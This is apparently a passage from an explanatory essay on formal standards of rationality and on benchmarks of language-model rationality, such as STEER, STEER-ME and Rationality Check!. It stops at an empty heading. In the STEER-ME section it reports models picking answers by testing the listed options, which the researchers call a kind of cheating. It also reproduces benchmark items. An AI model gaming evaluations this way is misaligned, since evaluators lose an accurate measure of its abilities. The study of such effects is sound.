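For example, suppose $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1. If an agent is indifferent between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, then $40 has a utility of 0.5. The agent is then offered either a 60% chance of $40 or a 25% chance of $100. The expected utilities are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so it should take the chance of $40, even though the other gamble pays slightly more on average ($25 against $24). An evaluator could predict this choice from the agent's earlier answer alone, and a different choice would be inconsistent.

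Utility is not the same as money. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) describes a woman who can repeatedly bet all her money on a fair coin toss, which either triples it or loses it. Each toss multiplies her money by 1.5 on average, so she should keep playing if she wants to maximise her expected wealth. After ten tosses, her expected wealth would be about 58 times her starting amount, but she would have a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of having nothing. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested that each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they are, which makes it reasonable for her to stop.

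An agent can be rational in this sense without calculating utilities. Doyle gives the example of a traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes. The traveller's choices may be the best available even if the traveller never compares the alternatives.

### Purchases and revealed preference

Economists can also infer preferences from what an agent buys. Suppose an agent buys apples and loaves on two days, with different prices each day:

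| Prices | Cost of 2 apples and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples and 2 loaves | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, loaves $2 | $10 | $8 | 2 apples and 4 loaves |
| Apples $2, loaves $1 | $8 | $10 | 4 apples and 2 loaves |

The agent bought more of each food when that food was expensive. When loaves cost $2, it bought two apples and four loaves, although it could have bought four apples and two loaves and kept $2 for more food. It therefore seems to prefer two apples and four loaves. When apples cost $2, it bought four apples and two loaves, which implies the opposite preference. If the agent wants more food rather than less and its tastes have not changed, no utility function for apples and loaves can explain both purchases.

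The Afriat efficiency index, named after the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how serious such a contradiction is. The evaluator shrinks the agent's budgets by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. At 90% of the original $10, the agent would have had $9 each day and could still have bought the $8 alternative with money left over, so the contradiction remains. At 80%, it would have had exactly $8, and its choices would be compatible with liking the two baskets equally. The index is therefore 0.8. Roughly, the agent's choices are consistent if we allow that it wasted up to 20% of its money. An agent with no contradictions scores 1.

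The score means little unless evaluators also check how often a random shopper would fail on the same budgets. If one day's budget allows everything that the other day's does and more, even random purchases cannot contradict each other. The score also measures only consistency, so a program can get a perfect 1 without any thought. A program that always spends half its money on apples and half on loaves would score 1 on any set of budgets, because its purchases maximize a simple utility function (apples multiplied by loaves).

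### From perfect rationality to bounded optimality

None of these standards allows for the time it takes to work out an answer. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took up that problem in 1995 in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which compares four things that AI researchers could mean by a rational agent.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. It must choose instantly, though it does not need to know everything. Real machines take time to compute, so no such agent can exist in any complicated environment. In his 2017 talk *Defining Intelligence*, Russell called perfect rationality a "nonstarter" as a goal for AI, because programs cannot maximise utility even in chess.

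Calculative rationality requires only that a program eventually find the action that was best when it started computing. A chess program can do this by searching every line of play to the end, but Russell and Subramanian note that this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program would lose on time before it found the move.

Metalevel rationality takes into account the time and computation that thinking requires. For each decision, the agent chooses the best combination of calculations and final action. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a similar idea in 1971. But choosing which calculations to do is itself a calculation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Rough versions are still useful, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead.

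Russell and Subramanian therefore propose bounded optimality, which means running the best program that the machine's hardware and time allow in its environment:

best program = the program *l* in *L* with the highest V(*l*, M, E)

*L* is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running program *l* on M in the environments E. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, though that number has about 20 million digits. At least one of them must do best at tournament chess, so this standard, unlike perfect rationality, can always be met.

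One of their examples has three decision procedures. The quick one takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and the careful one takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. These procedures could read addresses in a mail-sorting machine, where the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. When it arrives, the machine has to act on the answer from the best procedure it has finished. If it runs the quick procedure and then the medium one, it has the quick answer from 2 to 7 seconds and the medium answer from 7 to 10, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

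| Program | Expected reward | Expected reward on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Careful only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Which program is rational depends on the hardware. A program that relies on the careful procedure is optimal on the faster machine but a mistake on the slower one, where the next letter usually arrives before the procedure finishes.

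Limits on reasoning or memory can also change the right strategy in a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If two players with unlimited reasoning power know how many rounds they will play, betrayal is the only stable strategy. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that mostly cooperative play can be stable if both players are simple machines with limited memory.

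Bounded optimality goes further than the "bounded rationality" of the economist Herbert Simon. Simon wanted economists to replace the perfectly rational agent with one whose rationality fits the information and computing power that real organisms have (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 statement of the task). He mostly studied agents that stop searching once they find something good enough. Russell and Subramanian accept that this behavior describes many real decisions, but object that it does not tell a designer which program to build.

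Their own standard is hard to apply for a different reason. They could find the best program only for very simple agents, and they expected the strict version to be hard to achieve for more complex ones. They suggest a weaker standard, which accepts a program if, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine in sufficiently complex environments. Nobody knows the best program for the computers that run a large language model, so an evaluator cannot measure how far a model falls short of it, but can compare two models on the same task with the same time and computing budget.

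Some researchers use the same idea to defend human rationality. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) argues that limited mental resources can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. Russell notes that such explanations work "if you make enough assumptions". But an evaluator who can invent a new limitation for every mistake will never find an irrational agent, so each proposed limitation needs evidence beyond the mistake it explains.

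### Coherent agents with bad beliefs

Coherence does not make an agent sensible. Suppose it rains on one day in ten. A coherent forecaster assigns probability 0.95 to rain and 0.05 to no rain every day. An incoherent one assigns 0.15 to rain and 0.90 to no rain, which adds up to 1.05. A bookmaker could take a guaranteed five cents a day from the incoherent forecaster. But the coherent forecaster would pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, which is worth 10 cents on average. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is about 1.63 for the coherent forecaster and 0.18 for the incoherent one, so the incoherent forecaster is much more accurate.

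The usual reply is correct that coherence is a minimum requirement, since the incoherent forecaster would do better still if its probabilities added up to 1. But an evaluator who tested only coherence would rank the two forecasters in the wrong order. Pothos and Pleskac also report a lack of evidence that the kinds of incoherence people show do them much harm. People rarely face a bookmaker who knows all their probabilities and can make them bet. An evaluator should therefore test both whether a model's beliefs fit each other and whether they fit the evidence.

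An agent can be coherent and still pursue a terrible aim. Doyle warns that in everyday criticism, people often judge someone else's choices by their own preferences. Someone who calls a masochist irrational, for example, may only mean that they would not want the same thing. The masochist's choices can still fully meet the formal standards. Evaluators who care about a model's goals have to test those separately.

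### Whether any behaviour can count as rational

Another objection is that utility theory rules out almost nothing. For any sequence of actions, we can invent a utility function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to everything else. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the example of a robot that only twitches, which is perfectly rational if its utility function rewards twitching. The shopping program that paid $3 to get its own phone back may likewise be rational, if its utility function rewards swapping phones.

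The objection is correct if a utility function can depend on anything. To find an inconsistency, the evaluator has to decide what counts as the same option. The purchases of apples and loaves were inconsistent only because we assumed the agent cares about the food and not the prices or the day. If it liked having expensive things, both purchases would make sense.

Every test of consistent choice includes an assumption about what an agent may reasonably care about. The assumption is often easy to defend. Someone who asks a program to buy groceries does not want it to prefer a loaf just because it costs more, and a manager does not want advice that changes when a prompt describes the same outcome in terms of deaths rather than survivors. But the evaluator should state the assumption, because a low score may only show that the assumption was wrong.

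### Completeness and independence

Philosophers also dispute the axioms, starting with completeness. Suppose someone cannot decide between careers in music and law. If they were indifferent, an extra $500 a year in music should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. They seem neither to prefer one career nor to be indifferent, and it is hard to see why that is irrational.

Such a person can be vulnerable to a money pump. They swap the music job for the law job, since they prefer neither, and then swap the law job for a music job that pays $500 less than the original. Each swap was acceptable to them, but they end up with a worse job than the one they started with.

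In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that this does not show that preferences must be complete. The person can avoid the loss, and still have no preference between music and law, by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already given up. Thornley also criticised writers on AI who claim that advanced agents must maximise expected utility or else waste resources. Theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's show only that agents who satisfy the axioms behave like utility maximisers, so the axioms need a separate argument.

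John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences could often do better by committing in advance to certain trade-offs, and that these commitments would fill in the gaps. Thornley's policy also requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down, which a language model may be unable to do if it keeps no memory between conversations. Still, his argument is a good reason to let a model answer "no preference". If a test forces it to choose between music and law, its answers may vary at random, and the scorer will record an inconsistency caused by the test.

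The independence axiom conflicts with choices that many thoughtful people make. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two decisions. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance at $5 million.

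No utility function allows both choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, and u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, then taking the certain million implies that u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. Choosing the 10% chance of $5 million implies the opposite, that 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

A defender of the axiom can call these choices a mistake, but the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people may give extra weight to how badly a gamble could turn out. If she is right, a test that marks down the usual answers to Allais's problem penalises a reasonable attitude to risk. Evaluators can hardly avoid using expected utility, but violating independence is weaker evidence of irrationality than giving two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 1.2.

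### When simple rules do better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a more practical objection, that simple rules can beat the textbook method when information is limited. For example, to guess which of two cities is larger, the rule "take the best" uses only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them, such as whether a city has a top football team. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, on 20 prediction problems. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit the two methods (77% correct against 75%), but take the best was more accurate on new cases (71% against 68%) because regression had partly fitted chance patterns in the original data.

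This is an example of what psychologists call ecological rationality, which judges a rule by how well it works in a particular environment. Pothos and Pleskac contrast such theories with those that judge consistency with a mathematical standard.

Gigerenzer's results count against some ways of calculating an answer, but not clearly against coherence. An agent that uses the take-the-best heuristic to answer questions about cities need not hold contradictory beliefs. An agent that fully applied probability theory would also allow for the risk of fitting noise in the data, which ordinary regression does not do. The results fit well with bounded optimality too, since Russell and Subramanian judge the whole program by how well it performs. A test should therefore reward good answers and choices, whether or not the model carried out the textbook calculation.

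Sometimes the dispute is over which formal standard applies. The card problem with A, D, 4 and 7 is scored by the rules of logic, under which most people wrongly turn over the 4. Pothos and Pleskac cite a 1994 analysis by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who showed that people's choices make sense if they are trying to reduce their uncertainty about whether the rule holds. The instructions ask people to test the rule, so the usual scoring is defensible, but a low score does not prove that someone reasons badly in ordinary life.

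### Whether language models can be irrational

All these standards for belief assume that the agent has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an irrational agent, which breaks norms that apply to it, from an arational thing, to which the norms do not apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. They argue that the norms apply to some language models but not to others.

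Their argument starts from the idea that a false belief is defective because beliefs, unlike imaginings, are supposed to be true. Something has gone wrong if someone falsely believes that they are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not if they only imagine it.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. This training favors any picture of the world that improves prediction, whether true or false, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. Such a model also has no reason to be consistent, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions.

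Most models that people use have had further training, in which human raters reward some answers over others. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the purpose of being true and can count as beliefs. The norms of coherence then apply, so the model can be irrational. They accept that it is unclear exactly how much is required, since raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

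They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. The evaluator asks a yes-or-no question and looks at the probabilities the model gives to each possible reply:

strength of belief = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose an evaluator asks whether it will rain tomorrow. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.30, with the rest going to evasive replies such as "I can't predict the weather". Its strength of belief in rain is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. When asked whether tomorrow will be dry, the model gives "yes" 0.48 and "no" 0.32, so its strength of belief in dry weather is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6. This model has the same incoherent beliefs as the agent that lost $0.20 to the bookmaker.

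A fuller version of the formula includes every way of agreeing or disagreeing, such as "sure" and "never". Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if a model can lie. The method is also poorly suited to models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of an immediate "yes" may not match the conclusion they reach after reasoning.

An inconsistent answer is hard to interpret because it may be a failure of rationality, or the model may have faithfully learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by training new models on text with a known amount of contradiction. An evaluator can test Bayesian updating by putting a medical test result in the prompt and comparing the model's probabilities with and without it. This makes their claim that Bayesian updating does not yet apply to language models less convincing, since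 they base it on uncertainty about what would count as evidence for a model.

Extreme incoherence might suggest that a model has no beliefs to criticise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that when we attribute a belief to something, we expect it to act rationally given that belief. If a model's answers about rain changed with every rewording of the question, we could not say what it believed.

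For many practical purposes, evaluators do not have to settle this. Hofweber and colleagues recognise a thinner sense of "rational", which they associate with Russell. In this sense, an AI is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. A toaster that burns the bread is faulty but not irrational. Likewise, a patient who gets contradictory probabilities from a medical model has received bad advice, whether or not the model believes anything.

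### Which standards require knowledge of the agent's goals

The standards differ greatly in how much an evaluator has to know or assume about what the agent wants:

| Standard | What the evaluator must know or assume about goals |
|---|---|
| Coherent probabilities | Nothing |
| Accurate probabilities | Nothing, but the evaluator needs the true answers |
| Transitive preferences | Which differences between options matter to the agent |
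| Consistent purchases | The agent wants more of the goods, and prices do not affect how much it likes them |
| Expected utility | The agent cares only about the outcomes and their probabilities |
| Bounded optimality | The full utility function, as well as the machine and the environment |

Probabilities are the easiest to score, because an agent that assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has made an error whatever it wants. To test preferences and purchases, the evaluator must assume that the agent's tastes are stable and concern the right things, but does not need to know what those tastes are. For bounded optimality, the evaluator must specify the goal completely. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and as defining the designer's problem.

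Wrong assumptions about an agent's goals can make sensible behaviour look irrational. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who wants only money should accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down unfair ones. Pothos and Pleskac note that chimpanzees have sometimes followed the money-maximising strategy more closely than people do. This makes chimpanzees more rational than people only if fairness should not matter to the players.

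An evaluator can avoid guessing by giving the model a goal, such as "maximise the expected payout". But a low score may then mean the model misunderstood the instruction or gave weight to something else, such as the user's safety. Doyle points out that an artificial agent's preferences may also differ from those of its designer, its user and bystanders. A shopping assistant that consistently favours its maker's products could get a perfect Afriat score and still serve its customers badly.

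## What rationality tests of language models have found

Since 2023, researchers have tested the rationality of language models with economics problems, psychologists' puzzles, games and imaginary investments. The models have mostly done better on questions about probability than on choices between gambles. The results depend heavily on how researchers ask and score the questions. Most of the models tested date from 2022 to 2024, so the findings are more useful for judging the tests than for judging current models.

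### STEER

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that plan, buy or advise on someone's behalf. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) argue that people need a way to check such an agent's economic rationality before they trust it. A collection of typical tasks would cover only those tasks, so they started from the principles of good decision-making in economics and related fields and wrote tests for each one.

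STEER divides decision-making into 64 "elements", skills that have a right answer. The most basic are arithmetic, probability and logic. Others apply to decisions by a single agent, and include keeping preferences transitive and ignoring money already spent. The hardest involve games against other agents, or decisions for a group, such as running a vote or an auction. Raman and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 49 of the elements. They checked a tenth of the questions by hand and judged 98.5% of those valid.

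In one of their examples, Job P pays $75,972 a year. Job Q pays $69,183, with a 55.34% chance of a $15,882 bonus. Which job has the higher expected salary? For Job Q it is:

69,183 + 0.5534 × 15,882 ≈ 77,972

That is $2,000 more than Job P pays, so Q is the correct answer. A model that guessed would get half of these two-option questions right. STEER therefore also reports normalised accuracy, the fraction of the gap between guessing and a perfect score that a model has closed. A model that gets 75% of two-option questions right scores 0.5.

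The job question asks for the highest expected salary, so the answer doesn't depend on risk tolerance. Another example offers a guaranteed $10,000 or a 50% chance of $25,000, and asks only which to choose. STEER treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, so it counts the gamble as correct because it is worth $12,500 on average. But someone who needs $10,000 to pay a debt has a good reason to take the certain money. Raman and colleagues say they adopted this standard because it is simple, not because they think it is always right.

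Many elements depend on others. For example, to simplify a game by repeatedly ruling out bad strategies, an agent has to read a table of payoffs, keep track of what the other player believes and find the best reply to a known move. An evaluator can use these links to trace a failure back to a missing skill or to spot a bad test. Models did better at finding a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, than at ruling out bad strategies, which is supposed to be a prerequisite. Raman and colleagues concluded that their equilibrium questions did not adequately cover the games that can be solved by ruling out strategies.

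Users choose which elements, subjects and difficulty levels count, and STEER produces a report card from their choices. A hospital could count only medical decisions. A social scientist who wants a model to stand in for human volunteers could give marks for showing human biases. Because users set their own weights, two users may rank the same models differently, and Raman and colleagues accept that there is no correct overall ranking.

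Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4 Turbo did best. It answered 63.6% of questions correctly on average, closing about a third of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing. GPT-4 Turbo closed three quarters of the gap on the basic skills but did no better than guessing on the harder games. When it only had to find its best reply to a known move, it did slightly worse than guessing, scoring −0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0.

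Some scores changed greatly when the models explained their reasoning. One element tests for the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the same as the first with every chance divided by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. GPT-4 Turbo's normalised score on this element rose from 0.08 to 0.51 when it explained its reasoning. A rationality score therefore depends on both the model and how it is prompted.

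### STEER-ME and the answer options

The first benchmark left out most ordinary market decisions, such as how much a small farm should produce at a price it cannot influence. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) covered these with 58 elements and tested 27 models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the most accurate on the 13 elements it was tested on. Every other model did badly on at least some elements.

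In one question, John makes leather wallets and has 3.3 units of capital. If he adds *x* units, he can make 3.97 × (3.3 + *x*)^0.45 wallets tomorrow, which he expects to sell for about 2.74 each. He counts tomorrow's revenue at 37% of its value, and adding *x* units costs *x*². His profit is:

0.37 × 2.74 × 3.97 × (3.3 + *x*)^0.45 − *x*²

An economics student would find where the slope of this formula is zero, at about *x* = 0.44. But the question lists four possible answers, so the student could also solve it by trying each one. The profit is about 7.10 for 0.44, 7.01 for 0.14, 6.97 for 0.09 and 6.64 for 1.1. GPT-4o chose 0.44 by comparing the options. Raman and colleagues spot-checked correct answers to the profit questions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of them used this shortcut.

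When the researchers hid the options until GPT-4o had finished reasoning, its accuracy on these questions fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, close to chance. When models had to write their own answers, none got more than 10% right, but the researchers did not test o1-preview this way.

The shortcut is a rational way to choose, although Raman and colleagues describe it as a kind of cheating because it avoids the reasoning they wanted to test. A manager with four possible investments, for example, should compare their profits and take the best. The models lacked the mathematics to find a good option that nobody had listed, and capability benchmarks already test mathematics.

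Another result suggests that STEER-ME partly measures mathematical skill. Some of its questions come in two versions, one with exponents and one with simple linear formulas. Models that were relatively good at exponents lost less accuracy on the version with exponents. The correlation was 0.77, so skill with exponents accounted for about 60% of the variation in lost accuracy.

Other mistakes came from solving the wrong problem. Some questions asked for the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. In about half of its wrong answers to these, GPT-4o instead worked out how to get the most satisfaction from a given budget, a more familiar textbook exercise. Raman and colleagues worry about such errors because the answers look sensible and users may not be able to check them.

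### Puzzles written for people

In 2024 Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reasoning puzzles from research on human biases. The models made many mistakes, often different from the ones people make, and their answers varied when the researchers repeated a question.

Later models rarely fail the most famous puzzles. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, compared 20 models with people in six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality, which is how well a group of agents cooperates or solves problems together. They also tried a few reasoning models on the cognitive science tests. The human scores came from earlier studies. Some of the cognitive science results, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

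| Test | People | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card-turning problem, abstract version | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Avoiding an illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 17 scores | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Most models did worse than people in game theory. People averaged 0.72, while the best model, Google's text-bison, scored 0.78 and the worst scored 0.36. But most models scored higher than people in games that reward cooperation and coordination.

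### What counts as rational in "Rationality Check!"

Some of these scores depend on how a model describes itself, including all those in the psychology domain, which come from questionnaires. A model rates how far it agrees with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings", and agreeing raises its rationality score. So does reporting that it suppresses its emotions. Stanovich's CART, by contrast, leaves questionnaires on thinking styles out of its total score.

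The models' self-descriptions also conflict. They generally rated themselves as more analytical than people rate themselves, but all except GPT-4 also rated themselves as more intuitive. Most newer models described themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous decision-makers as well. A tendency to agree with any statement would explain these answers better than a high level of rationality would, and Sühr and colleagues had found that tendency in models' answers to personality questionnaires.

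The problem is less serious in cognitive science, where only four of the 17 scores come from questionnaires about thinking style. Without those four, the averages are almost unchanged at 0.57 for people, 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for o1.

The economics scores depend on a debatable view of risk. Zhou and colleagues give a model a higher rationality score for reporting that it takes fewer risks, but also for being less averse to losses, for example by accepting a gamble with a 50% chance of winning $80 and otherwise losing $50. A model willing to take good gambles could therefore gain on one measure and lose on the other.

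When the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma lasts one round, Zhou and colleagues use the rate of defection as the rationality score, because each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Each player earns 40 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 50 and the other earns 12.

They do the same when the game lasts ten rounds. Two copies of a model that defect in every round earn 250 points each and get a perfect rationality score, while two that cooperate in every round earn 400 points each and get a rationality score of zero. The scoring follows a standard argument. In the last round, a selfish player has no future cooperation to protect and will defect. Cooperating in the ninth round cannot change that, so a selfish player will defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first round.

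In the domain of collective rationality, the game has no fixed end and models score well by earning high payoffs. The two scoring rules are consistent in theory, because the argument for defection depends on there being a last round, and without one cooperation can be an equilibrium. A model can do well under both rules only if it adapts to the length of the game. A model that always cooperates would look irrational in the game theory domain and highly rational in this one, which may partly explain why the models did poorly in game theory and well in cooperation.

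The rational choice also depends on the player's goal, as it does with unfair offers in the ultimatum game. If the goal is to maximise the players' combined earnings, a model should cooperate even in a single round, because the total is 80 points if both players cooperate, 62 if only one does and 50 if neither does. If the prompt tells the model to maximise its own earnings, as the benchmark's prompts for some other games do, a model that cooperates is not following the instruction.

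### More rational beliefs, more human preferences

In an early test of preferences in 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide budgets at varying prices, in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing money. Its choices were more consistent than people's, as measured by the Afriat index. But its scores depended on how the researchers worded the choices. Its choices also varied less than people's, and following a fixed spending rule is enough to get a perfect score.

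Later models did worse on a stricter standard. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 16 questions that reveal biases in people. Ten were about beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample, and six were about preferences. The researchers asked each question 100 times and sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other.

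One preference question has two parts. In the first, someone gives you $1,000, and you choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, someone gives you $2,000, and you choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first part and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B took the safe option in both parts.

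The table shows how many questions each company's main model answered rationally, or like people, more than half the time:

| Model | Beliefs: rational (of 10) | Preferences: rational (of 6) | Preferences: human-like (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Older and smaller models gave fewer rational answers to belief questions and fewer human-like answers to preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions rationally and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, compared with ten for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On preferences, Claude 2 gave a human-like answer to one question and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so for three, compared with four for Claude 3 Opus.

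Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computing power help models find correct statistical answers, and that training on human feedback makes their preferences more like people's.

The result for preferences warrants caution. Someone who took the gamble in both parts of the $1,000 question would be consistent and, if they liked risk, could be maximising expected utility. Bini and colleagues class that answer as "other" and count only the safe choice as rational, while STEER assumes that agents are risk-neutral. A model could therefore get different rationality scores on the two benchmarks with the same attitude to risk.

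The prompt's format may also have affected the results. Each model was told to write its choice before a short explanation, so the explanation could not influence the choice. STEER found a much smaller certainty effect when GPT-4 Turbo explained its reasoning, and Ge and colleagues found that changing a gamble's wording had little effect on reasoning models. Human-like preferences may therefore be typical of models that answer immediately, rather than of advanced models in general.

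Prompting the models to be rational helped only slightly. When Bini and colleagues told them to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions, though the second increase was only weakly significant. Adding a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29% on the three questions where the researchers tried it.

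### Confidence, evidence and forecasts

A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions after it had learned to predict text, but less so after the further training that made it a useful assistant.

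STEER also tests Bayes' theorem. In one example, Tom scores in 55% of his rugby games overall and in 79% of games against lower-ranked teams, which make up 27% of his games. If he has just scored, the chance that he was playing a lower-ranked team is:

0.79 × 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.39

The question supplies every number, so it mainly tests whether the model can apply the formula. Updating on new evidence over a conversation is harder. In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a user over several rounds and learn the user's preferences from their choices. The models improved much less with each round than a program that applied Bayes' theorem. They did better after the researchers trained them to imitate that program, and the improvement carried over to other tasks.

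Bini and colleagues tested how language models forecast a series of random numbers in which each value depends partly on the one before. Suppose the average is 0, the latest value is 50, and a fifth of any deviation carries over to the next step. The best forecast is 10, but a forecaster who thinks three fifths carries over will say 30. People tend to overestimate how much carries over, and so did the smaller models. The larger models were close to correct one step ahead but made the same mistake five steps ahead. They also became more biased when the researchers gave them more detail about how the series worked.

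Forecasts of real events take time to check, but evaluators can test their consistency immediately. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked models logically related questions and measured how much a trader could earn from contradictions in the answers, as in a Dutch book. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. This supports using consistency as an early sign of accuracy, although the more capable models may have been better at both.

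### Puzzles the models may remember

Many rationality tests reuse decades-old puzzles, and models have probably seen both the puzzles and their answers in training. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by changing names and numbers in three well-known tests. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both versions, and the scores of most of the other seven models also changed little. All the scores are multiples of 1/17, which suggests there were only 17 questions and the differences amount to one or two answers.

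The changes were also too small to rule out models answering from memory. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the solver must say when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47. The researchers changed 48 to 24, which makes the answer day 23, but a model that remembers "subtract one" would get both right. A better check would change the puzzle so that the remembered method fails, such as by having the patch grow from nothing by the same area each day. It would then cover half the lake on day 24 of 48.

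STEER-ME can produce new questions automatically by moving a hand-written template to a new subject and filling in random numbers. A model is unlikely to have seen a particular question before and memorized its answer, but it may have memorized a method from many similar questions. The mistakes on the satisfaction questions suggest that models sometimes apply a familiar method where it does not belong.

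Memory is less of a problem for consistency checks such as Potash's, because the evaluator can invent the facts.

### Answering a question and acting on it

Most of these tests ask a model what it would choose, but an agent has to act, see what happens and choose again. What a model says it would choose can differ from what it does. In 2025 Thomas Schmied and colleagues studied Gemma 2, a small Google model, in a game with several buttons that paid out at different unknown rates. A good player tries each button often enough to learn which is best. In one experiment the researchers told the model how to calculate which button to try next, and it reasoned correctly 87% of the time. But even after reasoning correctly, it pressed the button that had paid best so far 58% of the time and the right one 21% of the time.

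The model would have scored highly on a multiple-choice test of the same calculation. Larger models may act more consistently with what they work out, but an evaluator would have to observe their actions to find out.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues asked whether models fully use their abilities when given a goal. The tasks involved gathering information, working out a solution and carrying out a plan. The researchers tested the necessary skills separately, predicted how well each model could do if it used them fully, and compared that prediction with its actual performance. For example, if a model's skills should allow it to score 80 but it scores 60, it has left a quarter of its potential unused.

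Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not fully use their abilities. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that encouraged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. This method comes closer to separating instrumental rationality from ability than a test of economics questions, because it compares each model's performance with its own skills. But it depends on measuring those skills correctly. If the researchers missed a skill that the full task requires, a model that lacked it would seem not to be fully using its abilities.

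### Whether rationality scores add anything to capability scores

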